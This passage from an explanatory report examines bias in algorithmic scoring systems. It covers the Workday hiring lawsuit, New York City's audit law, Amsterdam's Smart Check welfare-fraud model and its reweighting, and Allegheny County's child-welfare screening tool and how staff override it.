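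Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used different settings. Lin answered that everyone in the group shared one question, whether the AI system had a disparate impact on people over 40. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants seeking a court order to stop the practice did not have to prove they would have been hired. Claims for money could require individual evidence later.

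Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might therefore be invited to join. Lin replied that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The standard at this stage was low, and approval mainly allowed the plaintiffs to tell other applicants about the case.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday's filings describe three features built by two companies and trained on different data. Each of Workday's more than 11,500 customers decides which features to use. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who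 joined the age claim.

The company adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This undermines any argument that a rejection alone is evidence that the software played a part. The comparison does not test for bias, because the reports come only from people who joined the lawsuit. A test would compare how often the software gave good scores to similarly qualified older and younger applicants for the same jobs.

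Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone and face the same shortage of data. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove that the software caused a disparity.

### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to produce some of this evidence before anyone sues. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

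The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, or to test whether the scores predict job performance.

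Using the median can also miss a disparity among the highest scorers, who may be the only applicants an employer interviews. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit if it decides that its recruiters rely more on other things, and outsiders can't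 check whether they do.

The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city relied largely on complaints to find violations and received only two in the law's first two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who never learn that software scored them don't know to complain.

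### The federal retreat and the states' response

In 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. The agency relied partly on its own guidance about measuring disparities caused by AI and later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

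In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. That autumn, the EEOC moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints. The administration argues that the rules push employers to consider race and racially balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits, which it regards as discrimination. Supporters of the rules reply that applicants can almost never prove intent to discriminate, especially when a model has learned a pattern that nobody chose.

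The president's order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and applicants can still sue. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, before any lawsuit. Its withdrawal therefore removes one of the few ways to overcome the shortage of data.

In December 2025, another presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. According to the order, a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. Calling those results false assumes that the labels used to train the models are accurate, and labels taken from past hiring decisions may not be.

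Several states have moved the other way. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected attributes. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

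California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They are especially relevant to Workday because they treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a traditional hiring function, including through software. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, which should help applicants who sue. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results, so an employer that wants credit for its testing has a reason to disclose it. From January 2027, separate state privacy rules will require many businesses to tell applicants about automated decisions.

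### Treating a hiring score as a credit report

In January 2026, two applicants took a different approach and sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, in California. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from sources the applicants never see and rates their likely success in a job from 0 to 5. They argue that this makes each rating a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and dispute their credit files.

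If a court agreed, an employer would need an applicant's permission before getting the rating and would have to provide a copy before rejecting them because of it, so the applicant could correct mistakes. The claim does not require proof of a disparity, so it avoids the main obstacle in *Mobley*. But it would not by itself make a biased score unlawful, and an applicant could learn little from one rating about how the software treats a whole group.

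Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses information that applicants choose to share or that its customers supply. The law covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people for others to use, so part of the dispute is whether Eightfold does this or only provides software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. Workday relies on a similar distinction when it says that its customers make the decisions.

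### Europe's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers before any applicant is rejected. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must monitor the system and tell applicants about its use.

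These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly until the technical standards were ready. The EU has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

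## Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias from a welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both built models to find errors in welfare claims before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Rotterdam used its model for four years without testing whether it flagged some groups disproportionately. Amsterdam tested for bias, corrected its model and tested it again. The corrected model was biased in the opposite direction when the city tried it on new applicants.

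### Rotterdam's untested score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data.

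The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was trained on past investigations, each labelled by whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. They had found one in about half of the training cases, compared with 21% of cases in which the city chose recipients at random. People under 27 made up 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people, even though age affected the score more than any other input. According to the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random.

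Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the highest scores went disproportionately to people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script. It says similar internal assessments later found bias it could not remove, and it suspended the model in 2021.

Lighthouse Reports tested the model by copying the training records, changing one characteristic for everyone and scoring the copies. Records were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when they listed poor Dutch rather than good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when they listed a woman rather than a man. The reporters didn't have the outcomes of the investigations, so they couldn't tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

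Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that anyone who compared the model's inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy could have foreseen the bias against migrant mothers. Amsterdam did review the inputs and removed those that seemed most likely to lead to discrimination.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers normally read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

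The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them. It also wanted the model to be less biased than its caseworkers. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. If the score was above 0.56, the model flagged the application as worth investigating.

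The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a problem with the labels in this data. The city admitted that staff could interpret "worth investigating" differently. An explainable model shows how each input affects the score, but it can't show whether the staff who supplied the labels were right.

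The second problem was that more than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model was trained on cases of people who were already suspected, but the city planned to use it on every applicant.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

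| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the third row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

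Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530, 177 of them wrongly. The rates imply that 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group were labeled as worth investigating. As in the COMPAS example, the group with the higher base rate had more correct flags and more wrongful ones.

The city decided to equalise the last row, the share of each whole group that would be needlessly investigated. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Suppose a model flags half of non-Dutch applicants and a tenth of Dutch applicants, and a third of the flags are wrong in both groups. The groups would be equal on the rejected measure, but 17% of all non-Dutch applicants would face a needless investigation, compared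 with 3% of Dutch applicants.

There was also a practical reason to use the whole group. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing how many of the people who were not flagged had made errors, and a welfare office rarely investigates people it doesn't suspect. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), the city's general guide for developers, points out that a measure based on the whole group doesn't require this information.

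But wrongly flagging the same share of each group doesn't treat innocent people equally. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, and the labels were right about how many people were worth investigating, the false positive rate (the share of innocent people flagged for investigation) would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

The measure also depends on the labels. In the handbook's decision tree, developers decide whether they trust their labels before they reach any measure based on errors. The handbook says developers can trust the labels in most datasets, but that advice suited Smart Check's labels poorly.

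### Reweighting the training data

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city corrected only the differences by nationality, using reweighting.

The standard method gives each training example a weight that makes the label unrelated to group membership. Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, of 600 people with a Western nationality and 400 with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 300 of the first group (50%) and 260 of the second (65%) as worth investigating, which is 56% overall. The developer works out how many cases each combination would have if both groups had the 56% rate, then divides that number by the actual one:

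| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Cases at the overall rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 336 | 1.12 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 264 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 224 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 176 | 1.26 |

The developer then refits the model. A mistake on someone in the last row now counts 1.26 times as much as before, and a mistake on someone in the third row counts 0.86 times as much. If non-Western applicants more often have several addresses, the first model could improve its fit by using addresses as a proxy for nationality. This no longer helps in the reweighted data, because nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Addresses still raise the score if they predict errors within each group.

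Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. The method doesn't correct individual labels, and it treats the whole difference between the groups as something to remove. As with the police records in the earlier two-group example, this helps if the difference comes from biased staff but adds bias if the difference is real. Nobody can tell from the investigation files which is true.

In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

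After reweighting, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice because it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the data by migration background would not protect smaller groups within it, such as migrant women.

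### The pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city used Smart Check on all new welfare applications, nearly 1,600 of them. (The city's own accounts say the pilot began in April.) Applications the model flagged now went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether each was worth investigating. A second officer investigated those that were, and a third employee made the final decision.

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, reversing the gap that had led the city to change the model. Parents were still at a disadvantage.

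The model also failed at its main task. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, while the chance that an investigation found a real problem barely changed.

In its overview of the project, the City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, saying that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the reporters' account, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more wrong flags. The reporters' account has better support, because they worked from results that city staff calculated for them, while the overview has no figures. Their data also had a weakness, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, including how it had divided cases between training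 and testing.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city council agreed with the decision the following April.

### Why the bias changed direction

Overcorrection may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The city had deliberately weakened the link between non-Western nationality and a high score. But the reweighted model had performed almost equally for the two nationality groups on the earlier applications, where a simple overcorrection should already have been visible. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had made no correction for sex.

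#### Different applicants

The people who applied in mid-2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data. The same model can wrongly flag equal shares of two groups in one population and unequal shares in another. Suppose it flags everyone with several recent addresses, and 15% of applicants in each group have several addresses but have done nothing wrong. If that share rises to 18% among Dutch applicants and falls to 12% among non-Dutch applicants, the model will wrongly flag a larger share of Dutch applicants. The city had balanced the groups in a set of past investigations, so the balance was not guaranteed to hold for later applicants.

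This explanation fits the reversal of both gaps. No published evidence shows which characteristics of the applicants changed, though, so it remains a guess.

#### A threshold that was too low

The threshold is the best explanation for the extra investigations. Cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among applicants. The Public Safety Assessment has the same kind of mismatch in some places.

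If the real rate is 7% instead of 50%, and the inputs are equally informative in both populations, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of about 9%. The score means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27, and adjusting for the lower rate multiplies those odds by 7/93, which gives 0.096. A city that wanted to investigate only people with a real risk of at least 56% would have to set the threshold at about 0.94. The 7% figure is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

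Raising the threshold would have been easy, as Lighthouse Reports notes, and would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but it would not necessarily have closed the gaps between groups. Reweighting had balanced the groups at one threshold, and they might have had quite different shares of people just above a new threshold.

#### Unreliable labels

A flag counted as wrong only if staff later judged it wrong, so their judgement affected the measured bias as well as the training data. Suppose the model flags 100 non-Dutch applicants, 40 of whom have done nothing wrong. If investigators are too ready to find fault and clear only 30 of those 40, the records will show 30 wrong flags instead of 40. Prejudice against non-Dutch applicants would then make the model look fairer to them than it was.

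The pilot's labels also came from a different process than the first test's. Investigators in the first test rechecked old applications with nothing at stake, whereas officers in the pilot decided about real people, knowing that the model had flagged them. If officers judged men and women, or Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, differently under those conditions, the measured gaps could have changed even if the model scored everyone as before. Having two people judge the same applications without seeing the score would have shown how consistent the labels were.

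#### Small numbers

Chance could also explain part of the reversal. With 1,600 applications, the number of wrong flags in each group may have been small. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 40 of 800 men and 49 of 800 women. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce one at least that large only about one time in 30.

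The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one pair would differ by chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. More testing would have helped, because with four times as many applications and the same rates, the one-in-three chance in the first example would fall to about one in 20.

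The threshold probably accounts for most of the extra investigations, but it is unclear why the gaps reversed. Different applicants, inconsistent labels and chance could all have contributed. The pilot shows that success on past cases did not guarantee equal treatment of new ones, but it doesn't establish that reweighting caused a new bias against women and Dutch people.

### Improving one measure need not worsen another

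The reweighting narrowed the gap between groups in wrongly flagged people but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed when the groups have different base rates, and says that reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another.

That claim is too strong. The theorems behind the COMPAS dispute rule out perfect equality on certain measures at once, but not reducing disparities on several of them together.

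For example, suppose Amsterdam had found inputs that made the first model more accurate. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the new model correctly flags 290 and wrongly flags 100. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flags 360 and wrongly flags 110. The base rates are still 47% and 60%:

| Measure (Dutch / non-Dutch) | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% / 53% | 39% / 47% |
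| False positive rate | 26% / 44% | 19% / 27% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% / 33% | 26% / 23% |
| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | 14% / 18% | 10% / 11% |

Every gap is smaller but none has disappeared, which is consistent with the theorems. The model also catches more real errors in both groups.

Reweighting is more likely to involve a trade-off because it adds no information about applicants. It only changes how the model uses its existing 15 inputs, so lowering one group's scores tends to reduce both its wrong and its correct flags. The worsening that the reporters found for parents was also specific to this model, and a developer who had checked for it might have been able to reduce both gaps.

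### Bias in the caseworkers' decisions

Amsterdam also tested its existing process for bias, which few institutions do. It found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. The pilot showed the same pattern, while the first model had shown the opposite.

The resemblance to the pilot could be a coincidence. It could also mean that women and Dutch applicants more often submitted applications that looked suspicious but were in order, which would mislead both caseworkers and the model. The city could not compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced their first screening.

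When the city abandoned Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought the city had avoided this problem instead of dealing with it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

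One answer to Chen is that the city did not have to adopt the model, which would have been a new way to select people for intrusive investigations. The city could not show that the model was fairer or more effective than the existing process. That was a good reason not to adopt it, but it doesn't justify leaving the existing process unchanged.

### What officials and critics concluded

Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed the algorithm had "enormous bias". Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

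In March 2022, long before the pilot's results came in, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to stop the project. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, was not surprised by the pilot's results and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

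De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 to end the project because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. He suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Wrongly flagging someone would then do much less harm, though the city would still need reliable evidence of who was entitled.

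Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, similarly concludes that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination (*Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, 2026, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights). Under Dutch law, a rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to achieve it. Counts of wrong and correct flags can help show whether a group is worse off, but a court still has to judge whether a less intrusive method would work.

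In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's news site Cursor, Weerts added that a developer can meet a numerical target in many ways, some of which have nothing to do with why it was set. She partly agreed with Amnesty International's call for the Dutch government to stop using such algorithms, but thought some could work if developers took enough care. Because that care is expensive, she suggested it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

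## Allegheny County's child-welfare score and the people who can override it

In Amsterdam's pilot, an officer checked every application the model flagged. Agencies often present this kind of human review as the safeguard against a biased score. Much of the evidence on whether it works comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff at the county's child-protection hotline have used a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate, and supervisors can overrule it.

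### What the call screener sees

Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives call the hotline to report that a child may be in danger. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. An investigation can end with a court removing the child from home.

Before 2016, screeners could look up county records on everyone in the household. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they had little guidance on how to use the records and that the county couldn't tell whether they had looked at them. Screeners now read the allegation and the records before running the tool, which scores each child in the household from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score.

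If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "high risk protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. A low-risk notice, introduced in November 2018, recommends against investigating, and staff can override it without special approval. The investigators who visit families don't see the score.

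### Removal as a measure of danger

The first version of the tool combined two predictions: the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county did investigate. The county dropped the first prediction in 2018. Staff interviewed for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) said one problem with it was that some people, such as divorced parents, report each other in retaliation.

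Removal is also a proxy label, because it depends on what the agency and the courts decide. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same is true in Allegheny County, even a model that predicts removal perfectly will overstate the danger to Black children relative to white children. There is some evidence that the score also reflects real harm. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found children with higher scores were treated in hospital for injuries at higher rates.

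The county's description of the label has become less exact. An older Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as predicting out-of-home placement. The department's replacement page describes it as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

### Why some families have longer records

The model uses earlier hotline reports and records from the courts, the jail and other county systems, but it does not use race as an input. The first version also included records of public behavioural health treatment and welfare benefits. The second version dropped the benefits records and added birth records.

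The model's data are mainly records of contact with public agencies. A parent who sees a therapist at a public clinic may have a record, while a parent with the same illness and private insurance may have none. The model can't distinguish a family that has had no problems from one that paid for help privately. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so the length of a file can also act as a proxy for race.

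Six caseworkers and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families with a lot of public-system contact too high and those with little contact too low. The county had responded to this criticism by reporting that, for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without benefits. One supervisor pointed out that staff could still be right, because families on benefits may have other records, such as public mental-health treatment, that raise their scores.

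### The county's case for the tool

The county adopted the tool because it thought staff were using their records inconsistently. An analysis had found that staff declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If a model had assigned those risk levels, the figures measure how often staff disagreed with it, not who was right. An ethical review commissioned by the county approved of the tool, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives.

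The county also paid for an independent evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, which it published in 2019. Cheng and colleagues summarise the results as mixed. Decisions to investigate became more accurate, but decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' newer evaluation is more favourable. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the default is usually to investigate, it narrowed by 6 points, or about two thirds.

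The likely explanation is that staff had been investigating high-scoring Black families more readily than white families with the same scores, and the default led them to investigate more of the white families. The share of reports that staff turned down and that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children.

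This is good evidence that the tool made staff more consistent, but weaker evidence that decisions became fairer, because the study measures fairness partly by removals, which may themselves be biased. The overall gap also widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. The article discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county.

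### The score alone and the score with workers

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the score. For children reported between August 2016 and May 2018, they assumed that the county would investigate every child who scored 15 or more, the range that the tool labelled high risk. They then compared the result with the staff's actual decisions.

In April 2022, the county told Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues that it had used different data for its own analysis. Some identification numbers in the researchers' files were wrong, and the county supplied a corrected set. The researchers repeated their analysis with the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table uses the corrected figures. Its last row applies a stricter rule, under which the county would investigate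 only the cases the tool marked as mandatory.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The third row slightly exaggerates the workers' effect, because staff following that rule would investigate about 59% of these children, and they actually investigated 47%. But the rule in the last row selects only 27% of them and still produces a wider gap than the workers' decisions, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

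Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to using the comparison to measure the tool's effect, but it can still help in studying overrides, which change the score's results only when people disagree with it.

The researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the score. Staff most often disagreed because of facts missing from the score, which takes little account of what the caller has alleged. In one case, a family with more than 50 contacts with behavioural health services scored 20. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool recommended against investigating a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine,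 and the caseworker planned to override it.

Most staff said they didn't set out to narrow the racial gap. Five caseworkers did consider race, because they thought people were too quick to report Black families. Staff also overrode the score in both directions for both groups, which suggests they were judging individual cases.

A smaller gap may not be fairer. If more Black children were in danger, workers could have narrowed the gap by leaving some of them without help, and the data can't rule this out. In the original analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score was correct for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. These figures measure accuracy by whether a child was removed from home or reported again, although an investigation itself makes removal more likely. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer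 say whether workers or the tool were more accurate.

The first two rows of the table also show that the racial gap in the workers' decisions was nearly the same before the tool arrived. The workers may partly have carried on as before, so it is unclear how much their response to the tool affected the gap.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault provided a more direct test of whether people notice a bad score. For more than a year after the launch, the system sometimes read nonzero items in a family's records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared the displayed and correct scores with staff decisions. Most of the scoring errors were small.

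Psychologists describe two ways people misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias is following the machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is ignoring the machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is usually right. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and having to answer for a decision makes it less likely.

Hotline staff neither ignored the tool nor obeyed it in every case. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58% of equivalent cases before. But they investigated only 66% of the cases that the tool displayed as mandatory, even though turning one down required a supervisor's approval.

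Staff were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered investigations of almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, then opened cases for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly displayed a case as a mandatory investigation, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with about 45% overall. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but needless investigations are the error that critics of the tool worry about most.

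The study shows that people can catch a calculation error when they have the correct records in front of them. Correcting a biased label or an incomplete record is harder. If the county's files exaggerate a poor family's problems, a screener who checks the score against those files will find no discrepancy. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the corrected score as the right answer, so their results can't show whether staff would notice a fault in it. All the staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and later recruits may depend on it more.

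### Judges in Kentucky

Overrides can also add bias. Kentucky requires judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, but judges could override it. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), judges' decisions became more racially unequal than they had been before the scores, and more unequal than the recommendations.

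De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright found two causes. Judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more often, which can widen a gap even if every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose one county has 800 white and 200 Black low-risk defendants, another has 200 white and 800 Black, and judges in both release half of them without bail. If the first county raises its rate to 80% and the second stays at 50%, the combined rate becomes 74% for white defendants and 56% for Black defendants.

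In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the same reform only slightly increased releases, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. After accounting for regional differences in trends, she found no effect on racial gaps in detention. This fits the explanation that counties differed better than the explanation that individual judges overrode the scores, though the two researchers measured different outcomes.

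Allegheny County differs from Kentucky partly in what the score recommended. In Kentucky, overriding a low or moderate rating took away a chance of release, and Black defendants lost that chance more often. In Allegheny County, overriding a high score spared a family an investigation, and in the original data staff did this for 22% of all Black children and 18% of all white children.

### What a reviewer needs

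#### Information and time

A reviewer can improve on a score only with information the model lacks. Hotline staff hear the caller's account and can ask whether there is food in the house or a parent is using drugs. But having such information is not enough. The doctors who reviewed Optum's scores had their own knowledge of their patients, yet they corrected very little of the bias.

Allegheny County's files can hold hundreds of items about a family, and a screener may not have time to read them all during a busy shift. A score can help. In a randomised trial in another child-protection agency, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that giving workers a score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the trial found fewer hospital stays for injuries, possibly because workers could concentrate on other details of the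 allegation. Black children were only 4% of the children involved with that agency, so the racial result may not apply elsewhere.

#### Authority to disagree

Staff must be able to reject the score without much risk to themselves. In Allegheny County, supervisors have had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory flag. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues, "I have very limited power."

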